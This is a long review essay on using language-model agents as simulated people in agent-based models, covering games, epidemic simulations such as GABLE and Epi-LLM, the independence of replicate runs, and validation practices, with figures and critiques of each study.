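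*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024), by He, Wallis and colleagues in the *British Journal of Psychology*, provides more favourable evidence. The study covered the first 28 days of Chirper.ai, a social network where only chatbots could post, reply and follow one another. Human users wrote a short biography for each chatbot. Most of the 33,299 chatbots ran on GPT-3.5.

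People tend to associate with others like themselves, including on social networks, a pattern sociologists call homophily. The chatbots formed communities that closely matched the languages they used. Among the 17,746 that mostly posted in English, smaller communities formed around similar content. Nobody had instructed the chatbots to seek out similar ones, so the pattern emerged from their interactions.

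The pattern for language was strong, but the one for content was weak. The correlation between how often two English-language chatbots engaged with each other and how similar their posts were never exceeded 0.024, which accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation. The website may have contributed too. Each chatbot's feed could include posts it had searched for and posts from accounts it followed, so a chatbot that searched in Japanese would presumably see more Japanese posts. There was no human comparison group, so He and colleagues couldn't test whether the communities formed at a human rate or to a human extent. (He co-founded a company that simulates consumers with groups of chatbots.)

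### Results from newer models

Small open models might be too weak to play these games well. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer, mostly commercial models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. A developer might use models like these to run many agents at once. The versions of Grok and Qwen they tested don't reason at length before answering.

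Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, then with probability p they lose everything. An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep

40 × (1 − p)

which is 36 units at a 10% risk and 4 units at a 90% risk. Contributing makes sense for the group only when the risk is above 50%. Human groups in earlier experiments reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

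Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and the money could achieve nothing. Rewriting the prompt in neutral terms, without the instruction that the group "must" reach the target, didn't change this. When the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

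When asked separately which strategy paid better, several models answered correctly at different levels of risk, but then contributed the same amount regardless of the risk, so bad arithmetic alone doesn't explain their behavior. The models also adapted poorly to other players. When five scripted partners never contributed, the target was out of reach and the best response was to give nothing, but no model did that.

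At a high risk, groups of these agents would look much like successful human groups. One has to vary the risk to find that the agents' choices hardly depend on it. This failure to adjust would matter in an epidemic simulation, where caution should rise and fall with the danger. Huynh and colleagues did not run human groups in exactly their version of the game, so they can't measure how much the agents differ from people.

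Newer models therefore don't seem to have solved the problem, although none of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compared language models with people in strategic games, and each found at least one measurable difference. The differences weren't all in the same direction. One study found that GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people do, and another found that agents in a simulated market varied less than human traders.

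### How many observations is a simulated society?

A simulation with 1,000 agents may provide far fewer than 1,000 independent observations once the agents have talked to one another. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with groups of eight copies of Qwen3-122B.

The copies had the same instructions and settings, except that each received one of two short private briefs about how to divide a budget. In some runs, they discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they had the briefs but no discussion. All the agents filled in a personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after. The answers of agents that had talked changed by an average of 0.18 points more per trait. The difference was almost the same when the discussion concerned a different budget, and agents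 that had talked also changed more on average with each of five other models.

When agents spent the 30 rounds writing privately instead of conversing, they still showed about three-quarters of the extra change, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Much of the drift may therefore come from accumulating a long history of text rather than from conversation itself.

How much information is lost depends on the correlation between agents in the same run, not on the drift alone, because agents could all change and still vary independently of one another. The formula used earlier for shared errors converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent agents. Zheng and colleagues estimated the correlation at between −0.08 and 0.13, depending on the condition. At 0.13, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones.

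The loss grows with the size of the population. If the correlation stayed at 0.13, a single run with 1,000 agents would provide less information than eight independent agents. For a yes-or-no question with an even split, the standard error would be about 18 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the agents were independent. Ten separate runs of 100 agents would provide as much information as about 73 independent agents. The correlation could be quite different for other models or for choices in a game, but a researcher can't assume it is zero.

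Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend treating each interacting population as one observation, repeating the whole simulation, and running a matching version without interaction. Researchers who study human groups face the same problem, since people who have just played together aren't independent either. But human groups are expensive to recruit, while a modeller can rerun a simulation as often as the computing budget allows. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran most of their conditions once, then repeated the two main ones 20 times and got similar curves. The repeats give more certainty about how Llama 4 agents play the game, but they can't correct for differences between Llama 4 and people, because every run uses the same model.

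## What happens when language models make the choices in an epidemic simulation?

In the simulated town that Williams and colleagues built in 2023, GPT-3.5 chose each day whether each agent stayed home. Agents who stayed home met nobody, and agents who went out met up to five others. An infected agent stayed infectious for six days and had a 10% chance of infecting each susceptible agent it met, so it would infect about 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3 others if everyone always went out. It had no symptoms for the first two days, a light cough on day three, a light cough and fever on days four and five, and only a light cough on day six. The virus and the town had invented names, in case the model had picked up biases about real ones.

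Williams and colleagues first ran three versions of the simulation with 100 agents, ten times each. When the prompt contained no health information, the epidemic formed a single wave and continued until almost everyone had caught the virus. When the prompt described the agent's own symptoms, many sick agents stayed home and the peak was lower. When it also included the share of the town that was newly infected, healthy agents began staying home as cases rose. This reduced the peak and the total number of cases, and the epidemic lasted about twice as long.

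In larger runs, with 1,000 agents and the fullest prompt, the epidemic had one wave when each case initially infected an average of three others, and several waves when the average was 2 or 2.5. The simulated newspaper counts the agents who are on the fourth day of their infection and reports the figure the next day. This delay probably contributed to the repeated waves, as delays can in equation-based models.

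The waves don't require a language model during the run. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* put the formula it had fitted to 462 of DeepSeek's decisions into an equation-based epidemic model. The peak was a seventh as high as it was without feedback, the epidemic lasted roughly twice as long, and there was again one wave for a very contagious virus and several for a less contagious one. The waves are evidence that the agents respond to news of the outbreak, but many other response rules would also produce waves.

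Williams and colleagues did not check the agents' choices against human choices. They noted that the relationship between case numbers and going out had the same general shape as in several earlier studies of people, but did not compare its strength. In the later runs by Williams and Hosseinichimeh, a fitted curve puts the share of agents going out at about 91% when there were no new cases the day before, 49% when 2% of the town was newly infected, and 21% when 4% was. The simulation would still look plausible even if a real town responded half or twice as strongly.

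Some of the details look odd even without human data for comparison. Compared with feeling normal, a light cough multiplied an agent's odds of staying home by about 220, but a fever and a cough multiplied them by only about 140. Someone writing the rule by hand would presumably have made agents with a fever and a cough more likely to stay home than those with only a light cough. Williams and colleagues describe elderly agents as more likely to stay home, but the oldest agent was 64 and they detected no effect of age in their regression.

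Williams and Hosseinichimeh expected agents with enough savings to stay home more, but found that the share who went out rose by about nine percentage points. They suggest that the model treats people who work without needing the money as people who enjoy their work. The wording may also have contributed, because the sentence added to the prompt described the agent as going to work "even though" it has savings. A modeller who used this prompt to represent financial support such as sick pay could get the direction of the policy's effect wrong.

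In follow-up work for a Virginia Tech dissertation, Williams and colleagues ran the same simulation with 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most configurations, a persona's traits changed its choices in the same direction, but the size of the effects differed several-fold. A model's size, version and release date did not predict how its agents would behave collectively, so switching to the newest model will not necessarily give a better answer. The dissertation concludes that the method is best suited to qualitative claims and weakest for the quantitative ones that modellers usually want.

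### From 1,000 agents to 8.4 million

In June 2023, a run with 1,000 agents could take more than 90 hours and cost about $20. A run of 68 simulated days needs 68,000 decisions, so each decision took about five seconds and cost about 0.03 cents. At that rate, one decision for each of New York City's 8.4 million residents would cost around $2,500 and take 15 months if the queries ran one at a time.

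Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, made a simulation of this size feasible by querying GPT-3.5 about types of person, which they call archetypes. Their prompt gave the agent's age group, sex, part of the city and income, along with recent case numbers, how long the pandemic had lasted and any stimulus payment. Many residents share all of these, so they would all receive the same prompt. The program therefore sends each distinct prompt to the model M times and calculates

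p = number of "yes" answers / M

Each agent of that type then takes the action with probability p. If two of three replies for a type are "go to work", each agent of that type has a 67% chance of going to work, and about a third stay home.

This took about 400 queries to produce one weekly decision for all 8.4 million agents, instead of one query per agent. At the 2023 rates above, that reduces the cost from $2,500 to 12 cents and the time from 15 months to half an hour.

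The estimates of p are rough, though, because three replies can only give 0, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the model would answer "yes" 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that all three replies are "yes", and then every agent of that type does the same thing. With GPT-3.5, using six replies instead of three improved the match to employment data.

Archetypes also remove most of the appeal of language-model agents for representing individuals. The prompt leaves out Dana's manager, her children and what she did last week, so she is interchangeable with thousands of other people of her age, sex and income. Adding such facts quickly cancels the reduction in queries. Ten more yes-or-no facts could split each archetype into 1,024, raising the number of queries from 400 to about 410,000. Agents also draw a new action each time, so they have no lasting habits beyond those of their archetype, much as under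 the earlier rule that gave everyone with sick pay the same odds.

To test the method, Chopra and colleagues simulated infections and unemployment in New York from December 2020 to April 2021, calibrated the simulation to real data and forecast what came next. They compared archetypes with hand-written rules and with individual language-model agents. Each method that used a language model was allowed 300 queries per step, so the version with individual agents simulated only 300 of them and scaled the results up to the whole city. The table gives the square roots of the reported mean squared errors because they are easier to compare.

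| How agents choose | Agents simulated | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 6.4 | 54 |
| One query per agent | 300 | 7.5 | 66 |

Archetypes did much better on infections and somewhat better on unemployment, but the hand-written rules were a weak baseline. Infected archetype agents could isolate and stop infecting others, while the rule-based agents' infection formula had no term for isolation. The large gap may therefore mostly show the value of letting people react to an epidemic, which Rahmandad and colleagues had already demonstrated with one small set of equations. A fairer test would give the rule-based agents a simple rule for becoming more cautious as cases rise. The poor result for individual agents doesn't show that individual detail is harmful, because an outbreak among 300 people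 poorly represents one among millions.

Chopra and colleagues also compared official employment figures with the agents' willingness to work. The match improved as they added disease and stimulus information to the prompt, but the correlation over time was positive in only three of New York's five boroughs. If the signs were random and independent, at least three would be positive half the time. The prompt described a pandemic in a named place, so GPT-3.5's answers could reflect training text about New York. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of contamination remains an open problem.

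With this method, a modeller can easily add an influence on behaviour by editing a sentence. Chopra and colleagues added 30 weeks to the stated length of the pandemic to represent fatigue. The agents isolated less, and the simulated wave grew. In an ordinary ABM, the modeller would have to add a term to the rule but would know how strong the fatigue was. Here GPT-3.5 determines that strength, and nobody compared it with how quickly New Yorkers tired of restrictions.

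Other groups are working on the same problem of scale. *LLM-powered reasoning in agent-based modeling* (Moon, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid of a language model and an ABM, designed to scale, with COVID-19 in Salt Lake County as a proof of concept.

### Contact diaries from France

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's contact diaries instead of short descriptions. Before the pandemic, participants in a French survey listed everyone they met on an ordinary weekday, including each contact's age and where they met. The paper's system, GABLE, gives a language model one participant's diary along with a week's restrictions and epidemic figures. The model returns a decision to keep or drop each contact. A program combines these decisions into a table of how often each age group meets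 every other, and an equation-based model uses the table to simulate infections. When forecasting, GABLE adds the simulated hospital admissions to the next week's prompts.

Mao, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini on the period from March 2020 to July 2021. In the first lockdown, simulated average daily contacts fell from 12.7 to between 3.2 and 3.7, depending on the model, compared with 3.4 in estimates based on mobility data. GPT-4o mini best matched the timing of changes in those estimates, with a correlation of 0.85, but it underestimated the level of contact, which the researchers had to multiply by a median of 1.59 to reproduce hospital admissions. Gemini's correlation was lower, at 0.74, but its contacts needed a factor of only 1.13.

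The same adjustment makes total admissions a weak test. After the researchers scaled contacts down, even the simulation that used pre-pandemic contacts throughout came within about 2% of total admissions. But it overestimated admissions of adults under 65 by 24% and underestimated those of older people by 10%. With GPT-4o mini's contacts, the errors were 10% and 3%. These results by age are better evidence for the language model than the totals, because the researchers had not fitted the simulation to admissions by age. Mobility-based contacts also performed well, and no version was best for every age group.

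GABLE did better in forecasts for autumn 2020. Its average error score over four weeks was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the version with mobility data and more than 3,000 for three statistical methods. It only equalled the best statistical method one week ahead, but did better at longer horizons, where the version with mobility data had to use the latest level of contacts for every future week. As with the New York simulation, this comparison favours any method that lets people react, and Mao, Li and colleagues did not include a simple formula linking contacts to admissions. GABLE's largest errors came when France introduced a lockdown that the forecast had not included.

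The language model could distinguish between policies that score the same on a single measure of strictness. Two alternatives for the end of lockdown, closing schools and waiting another week, had the same average score on an index of government restrictions. Compared with what France did, closing schools cut simulated contacts by 16%, mostly among young people, while waiting cut them by 3%. The difference is sensible, but France took neither step, so nobody can check the size of either reduction.

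GPT-4o mini's training data may also have included accounts of the French epidemic. Mao, Li and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the virus, and got similar results when they removed further clues or identified the episode. That is reassuring, but the results would also be similar if the model had recognised the episode every time. They acknowledge that only a new epidemic would resolve whether it had.

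### Agents with real participants' beliefs

Epidemic games can record what each person chose, which France's hospital data can't. *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information*, the protocol for a trial using such a game, describes a phone app that uses Bluetooth to detect which participants are near one another and surveys their attitudes. In *App-based Epidemic Game to Model Belief-Behavior Mapping and Cost Incentives*, Colubri, Grozdani and colleagues (2026) used a game of this kind to run a randomised trial of voluntary quarantine at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad.

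*The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) used the participants' survey answers to build language-model agents for a simulated version of the game. Each agent received four scores from 1 to 6, based on the Health Belief Model: how likely it thought infection was, how serious infection would be, how confident it was that it could follow quarantine, and how well it thought quarantine worked. Each score averaged a question about real diseases with one about the game, so the severity score combined fear for one's health with fear of missing out on a gift card.

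Once a day for 15 days, the language model received the agent's scores, health and points, along with the share of the agent's contacts who were ill, and output whether the agent should quarantine. Quarantining earned the agent 5 points and prevented infection that day. Staying active earned 10 points in one group and 15 in the other.

A player who knew the odds could calculate when to quarantine. In the simulation, infection kills an agent about 30% of the time, and a dead agent loses all its points. If an agent has 50 points and expects to earn another 100, an infection would reduce its expected total by about 45 points. Going out for 5 extra points is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of infection that day is below 11%, and going out for 10 only if it is below 22%. The language models couldn't do this calculation because their prompt didn't give the death rate and mentioned only "possible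 large penalties".

The share of agents in quarantine peaked on day six at 58 to 65%. The paper's abstract gives this range for the four language models tested, but according to the results section, it comes from four runs of one model, GPT-OSS 120B, with prompts naming different countries. In those runs, only about 4 to 6% of agents quarantined during the first three days. The epidemic peaked later and lower than without quarantine, but it still infected 96 to 98% of the population.

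To compare agents with participants, Ferencz and colleagues used regression to see how well beliefs and the cost of quarantine predicted who quarantined. The resulting pseudo-R² was 0.055 for the agents and 0.072 in the human trial. The version they used for the agents is

pseudo-R² = 1 − (L₀ / L₁)^(2/n)

where n is the number of agents, L₁ is the probability that the regression gives to the observed choices, and L₀ is the probability if it ignores beliefs and cost and treats everyone alike. At 0.055, including beliefs and cost raises the probability of each agent's record by an average of just 3%. In other words, they reveal very little about who will quarantine, among either agents or people.

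The similar pseudo-R² values don't show that the agents behaved like the participants. A pseudo-R² measures how well the predictors account for the choices, so it would be the same if every agent had made the opposite choice. The low values could also have different causes. People have many reasons for their choices that the survey didn't record, while the agents' choices also depended on their health, their points, how many contacts were ill and the model's randomness.

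Each extra point on severity raised an agent's odds of quarantining by about 39%, and agents that thought infection more likely tended to quarantine more. Among agents with low belief scores, a higher cost reduced quarantine by about 42%. In the human trial, stronger health beliefs changed how much the cost mattered, but the agents showed no detectable sign of this. Agents that were more confident in their ability to quarantine did so slightly less in the low-cost group, which is hard to explain.

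The epidemic also differed between language models. Agents running on Llama 3 70B kept quarantining the longest and had the fewest infections, while the epidemic peaked higher with Nemotron 120B. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 120B gave similar results to each other. But Ferencz and colleagues ran each model only once, so they couldn't tell whether the differences came from the models or from chance.

Ferencz and colleagues measured how random the models' choices were by repeating identical situations ten times. Llama's agents nearly always made the same choice, while Nemotron's gave their more common answer only about 72% of the time. Ferencz and colleagues suggest that more variable models may represent real people better. That would be true of people who are individually unpredictable, but randomness in each agent's choices is different from lasting differences between people, which the survey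 beliefs were supposed to supply.

Changing the country named in the prompt between China, Iraq, Kenya and the United Kingdom made no detectable difference to quarantine, and the final number of infections ranged only from 436 to 447. The prompt's wording may explain this, because it described location as something that affects crowding and exposure and didn't mention trust in government or attitudes to rules. Adding the paragraph about location did change the course of the epidemic compared with a run without it.

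*An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* used language models to decide whether simulated residents of San Francisco and Atlanta would report a flu-like illness. Income and education accounted for most of the variation in reporting, while geography, the wording of the message and the choice of language model had smaller effects.

### Stating a relationship and generating it

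The Baghdad comparison covers a few relationships in one game. In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026; not the Mao who led the French study) tested 28 relationships that other researchers had found among people who inject drugs. For example, people who are homeless inject in public more often, and people who share syringes are more likely to have hepatitis C. A simulation of the virus would need to get many of these relationships right, since they determine who infects whom.

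The researchers took 224 profiles from a simulated population designed to resemble people who inject drugs in Chicago. They gave language models each profile twice, once with stable housing and once without housing, and had them generate 11 outcomes, such as how often the person injected, shared syringes or overdosed. Separately, they asked the same models directly whether the relationship between housing and each outcome was positive or negative. They didn't run an epidemic simulation.

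| Model | Named the right direction | Generated the right direction | Effect of housing changed sign after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 28 (93%) | 18 of 28 (64%) | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 of 28 (89%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 of 28 (82%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 43% |

All three models could state far more relationships than their simulated people showed. Each correctly answered that people who inject drugs more often tend to smoke or snort them less. But the correlation between the two was 0.85 among Claude's simulated people and 0.45 among GPT-OSS's. Among DeepSeek's it was negative, as it should be, but close to zero (−0.07).

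Some outcomes never varied. Claude and DeepSeek put nobody in treatment for drug addiction, whatever their profile or housing, and DeepSeek produced no overdoses. This accounts for much of the low scores, because an outcome that never varies can't be related to anything. Leaving out the relationships that were impossible to calculate raises Claude's score to 82% and DeepSeek's to 72%. These higher scores overstate how well the models did, because a simulation that used their outputs would still have nobody in treatment.

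The last column of the table compares each profile's results under two prompts with the same intended meaning. For GPT-OSS, rewording the prompt changed the sign of the effect of becoming homeless for 43% of the combinations of profile and outcome. Some of these effects reversed, and others changed to or from no effect. The models' direct answers about relationships were mostly more stable, with 3 to 13% changing after rewording.

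One reason for the gap is that giving the most likely answer for each person can erase differences between groups. Suppose 30% of homeless people and 20% of housed people share syringes. The correct answer to a question about the population is that homelessness goes with more sharing, but the most likely answer about any one person is "no" in both groups. A model that always gives the most likely answer produces a population in which nobody shares and housing has no effect. To reproduce the relationship, it would have to answer "yes" for 30% of homeless profiles and 20% of housed ones. Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind set the temperature to zero, which encourages the most likely answer, and this is probably why nobody was in treatment. The best-guess rule for sick workers failed in a similar way.

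Relationships between outcomes are even harder for the model to reproduce. It handles each profile in a separate prompt, without seeing the rest of the population, so it can't check whether its 224 answers combine into the right pattern. It may also generate behaviors by association. For example, a profile that suggests heavy drug use could lead it to generate a lot of both injecting and smoking, although in the real population one tends to replace the other. This would explain why Claude got the direction right for all seven relationships with housing, which the prompt changed explicitly, but for only 11 of the 21 between outcomes that it had to generate itself.

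Part of the gap may come from how the test was designed. The published housing studies compared people who are homeless with people who aren't, and these groups differ in many other ways. Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind changed only the housing in each profile, so a perfect simulation could show a smaller effect than the studies did, or sometimes none. This problem applies only to the seven housing relationships and can't explain the errors in the other 21.

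Getting the direction of an effect wrong could matter for policy even when the effect is small. In GPT-OSS's choices, simulated people were slightly less likely to use someone else's syringe when they were homeless, although the model had correctly identified that homelessness makes this more likely. In a simulation of hepatitis C based on these choices, a housing programme would appear to increase syringe sharing. Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind recommend choosing a model by how well it reproduces the relationships that matter for the question, and using explicit rules for the relationships it gets wrong.

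The same models did better at a task closer to their direct answers. They received the profiles of 70 participants in a New York health survey, half of whom had antibodies to hepatitis C, and gave each participant a risk score. When one participant with antibodies was compared with one without, the models had scored the one with antibodies higher 78 to 85% of the time. The profiles included whether the person had ever injected drugs, which must have helped a good deal.

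### Which of the four tests each study applied

The table includes only comparisons with data on people. It leaves out, for example, the variation in days at home among the agents in the 2023 simulation, because nobody compared it with the variation among people.

| Study | Aggregate outcome | Spread across people | Conditional response | Particular person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | General shape of epidemics only | No | General shape only | No |
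| Chopra and colleagues | Infections, unemployment and work | No | Indirectly, through changes in work over time | No |
| Mao, Li and colleagues | Hospital admissions and estimated contacts | Between age groups only | Changes in estimated contacts over time | No |
| Ferencz and colleagues | No | No | Effects of beliefs and cost | No |
| Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind | No | No | Direction of 28 relationships | Only for infection risk scores |

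None of the five compared the variation in choices among agents with the variation among people, and none tested whether an agent made the same choices as the person it represented. Ferencz and colleagues came closest to being able to run the second test, since the game recorded when participants quarantined and the agents had those participants' beliefs. Comparing each agent with its participant day by day would be unfair, because the agents met different contacts and caught the virus at different times. But one could give a language model the situation a participant faced on a given day and compare its choice with the participant's.

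## Do more lifelike agents make a simulation more useful?

Language-model agents can talk, remember what has happened to them and give reasons for their choices. They seem to answer the old complaint that people are too complicated for agent-based models to capture with a few if-then rules. But critics also complained that modellers seldom checked their simulations against reality, and lifelike agents may make that problem worse.

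### How researchers check their simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that try to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used one as their main evidence. Typically, people or another language model judged whether the output was believable, or the researchers pointed out that it resembled a familiar social pattern.

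About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older ABMs. But many of these comparisons measured the wrong thing. If a simulation aims to show how a social network's feed algorithm affects its users, the researchers would need to check what agents share and whom they follow. Showing that the simulated posts read like human ones doesn't help much.

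Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run, probably in part because of the cost. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 agents each have ten interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the language model. With 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, a run cost $5 on GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. A sweep of two parameters over ten values each, with ten repeats of every combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. On the larger GPT-4.1, a run cost $100, so the same sweep would cost $100,000. The paper gives the figure as $500,000, which looks like a mistake. A laptop could run the sweep with an ordinary ABM of this size.

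One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have counted slightly differently. The review also left out studies whose agents don't interact, including some of the most careful work on language-model agents, such as the study with 1,052 interviews.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 prominent studies, 14 of which had human data or published findings to compare with. All 14 checked the average behaviour, but only nine checked the spread. In seven of those nine, the agents varied less than people did, and none of the 21 studies explicitly claimed to match the human spread. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as those about tipping points, and only four of these checked both the average and the spread.

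Wu and colleagues also found that 20 of the 21 studies had at least partly tested whether their results held up under changes, for example to the prompt or the model. This may still be compatible with the finding that most studies relied on one run, because Wu and colleagues chose papers from leading AI conferences and other highly cited work, and because researchers can try several prompts while running each only once.

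They suggest that agents with a realistic average but too little spread can still support qualitative claims about a group. Their example is a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. A researcher could use these agents to find the popular strategies, but not to estimate how many people use each one. In a case like Granovetter's riot, even a qualitative claim would be unsafe, because the spread determines whether a riot happens.

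### Rebuilding a simple model with talking agents

Lifelike agents could cause difficulties even if they matched people well. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, argue this with a thought experiment about the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass introduced in 1969 to describe how new products spread. If F is the share of people who have already adopted a product, the share who adopt it per year is

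(p + qF)(1 − F)

where p is the influence of advertising and other outside sources, and q is the influence of people who already have the product. The last factor, 1 − F, is the share who have yet to adopt it.

If p is 0.01 and q is 0.15, new adoptions peak after about 17 years, at 4.3% of the population per year. Doubling q moves the peak to year 11 and nearly doubles its height, to 8%. Doubling p moves the peak to year 12 but only raises it to 4.8%. A modeller can therefore see how advertising and imitation affect the curve differently. In the agent-based version, an agent adopts the product in a given year if one random number is below p or another is below q times the share of its neighbours who have it.

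Zeng and colleagues imagine replacing this rule with conversations among 100 language-model agents, including a technology enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. They didn't build the model, but they describe five dilemmas a modeller would face.

The first dilemma is how to represent time. A step in the Bass model usually represents a year, while a conversation takes minutes. A modeller can either let one chat between Novy and Stony stand for a year of changing opinions, which nobody knows how to validate, or simulate all their chats and produce huge amounts of trivial text.

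The modeller must also decide how freely the agents can talk. Without limits, they might discuss the weather or never finish. Restricting them to ten rounds of conversation about the product prevents this, but it also suppresses the spontaneity that was the reason for using a language model. Zeng and colleagues describe this as moving from modelling decisions to "staging decisions".

A modeller may also be tempted to add a rule for adoption. The prompt could tell agents to adopt the product once enough of their friends have it, or the program could make them adopt it after seeing six advertisements. Either rule would work, but it would make the conversations unnecessary. Without such a rule, agents have to decide based on what they remember of past conversations, so the modeller needs to build a reliable memory system.

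The fourth dilemma is how consistently an agent should stay in character. Stony shouldn't buy an untested gadget just because Novy falsely tells him he has seen it work. But real traditionalists change their minds over decades, so an agent that always stays in character is also unrealistic.

Finally, the modeller has to understand the result. If adoption rises too quickly in the Bass model, the modeller can lower p or q. In the language-model version, the cause might be the prompt, the personas, the memory system or the language model itself, and reading thousands of conversations is unlikely to reveal which.

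These problems are worst in models that need years of conversation. In Williams and colleagues' epidemic simulation, each agent made one decision a day without talking to anyone, so the first two dilemmas hardly arose. A modeller can make some progress on the last dilemma by removing a fact from the prompt and comparing many runs, or by fitting a formula to the agents' choices, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* did. But the formula turns the agent back into a rule, which brings back the third dilemma.

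### Usefulness depends on the purpose

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They list five problems with simulated research participants: too little diversity, inaccuracies about particular groups, excessive agreeableness, humanlike answers produced by unhumanlike processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They think all five are tractable, and suggest remedies such as richer personas, fine-tuning on human data, and prompting the model to predict what people would do instead of role-playing a person. In their view, researchers can already use simulated participants for pilot and exploratory studies, but large policy experiments are among the hardest uses.

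Some of their best evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the average effects in 70 US survey experiments. After an adjustment for measurement error, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's predictions. But Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt's team didn't report GPT-4's accuracy on the results that people found hard to predict, where accuracy would matter most for making discoveries. Predicting the result of a survey experiment also involves no interaction between agents, so this success doesn't answer Larooij and Törnberg's concerns about simulated societies.

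Anthis said in July 2025 that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements (Stanford University, 2025). Newer models have since made interview-based agents more accurate on surveys, but not consistently more accurate in economic games.

How much these problems matter depends on what the simulation is for. A simulation meant to explain an outcome has to produce it for the right reasons. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of multiplying numbers using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. The sticks give correct answers, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, a simulated social network might become polarised because of its feed algorithm, the pattern of connections or just the wording of the prompts.

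Zhao and colleagues recommend specifying which part of a simulation represents which real cause, and then testing that claim. For example, a researcher could make the algorithm promote popular posts less and see whether polarisation falls. I think this could explain something about the algorithm even if no one knows how the language model works internally. The agents would still have to react to posts roughly as people do.

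A forecast can be useful without explaining anything. Zhao and colleagues note that a barometer helps predict the weather without causing it. If a language-model simulation regularly forecast epidemics better than good alternatives, it wouldn't matter much how the agents reached their decisions. The French simulation with contact diaries did fairly well on this test. But lifelike agents aren't necessary for good forecasts. Rahmandad and colleagues' small set of equations did better than most of the American COVID-19 models without representing individuals at all.

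Testing a new policy is harder, because there is no past record to check against. Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulation used for this needs plausible mechanisms, and that reproducing a known pattern isn't enough. ABMs don't automatically meet this standard, since the compliance rates in CovidSim's lockdown scenarios were assumptions. But anyone could look up the assumed rate and try a different one. A language model's response to a policy isn't written down anywhere, and it can go in the wrong direction, as when the option to punish reduced contributions in some of SILICA's games.

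Language models are better suited to another kind of policy rehearsal, in which officials practise a conversation. For example, a health department could use them to prepare for a public meeting about a quarantine order. Zeng and colleagues list negotiation, role play and training among the areas where language-model agents can be better than rule-based ones. These uses depend on the conversation itself, so the agents' choices don't need to be added up into a curve.

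The two sides largely agree that language-model simulations can help generate hypotheses. Larooij and Törnberg suggest using them for early theorising, Wu and colleagues see hypothesis generation as one of the main purposes of social simulation, and *Validating language models as study participants* describes prompt engineering and fine-tuning as useful for many exploratory tasks. If an agent representing Dana goes to work because her manager cut her hours after her last absence, a researcher can ask real workers whether this happens to them. If it doesn't, the researcher has wasted only one survey question. But agents that run on the same language model may keep suggesting the same reasons, and some of those will come from studies described in its training data.

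### What an analyst can do with each method

Suppose an analyst wants to know how sick pay would affect an epidemic. In an ABM, the analyst can give every worker sick pay without changing any other assumption. With language-model agents, the analyst adds a sentence to the prompt. Anthis and colleagues point out that text conveys more to a language model than its literal meaning. Telling the model that Dana has sick pay might also suggest that she has a secure job and a considerate manager, in which case the simulation would show the combined effect of all three.

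An analyst who keeps an ABM's code and random seed can reproduce a run exactly. Language-model agents are harder to rerun, because a company can change a model or its hidden prompts. Zhao and colleagues' checklist for modellers therefore includes random seeds, model versions and hidden prompts. An analyst can save every reply and replay the run, but changing any assumption puts the agents in new situations that require new replies, and the company may have withdrawn the model by then. Analysts can avoid that problem by downloading an open-weight model.

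Larooij and Törnberg cite earlier work on ABMs' own poor record, which found that researchers could almost never replicate published models and that some results came from software bugs. Modellers can largely prevent these failures by publishing their code, as the dispute over Schelling's model showed.

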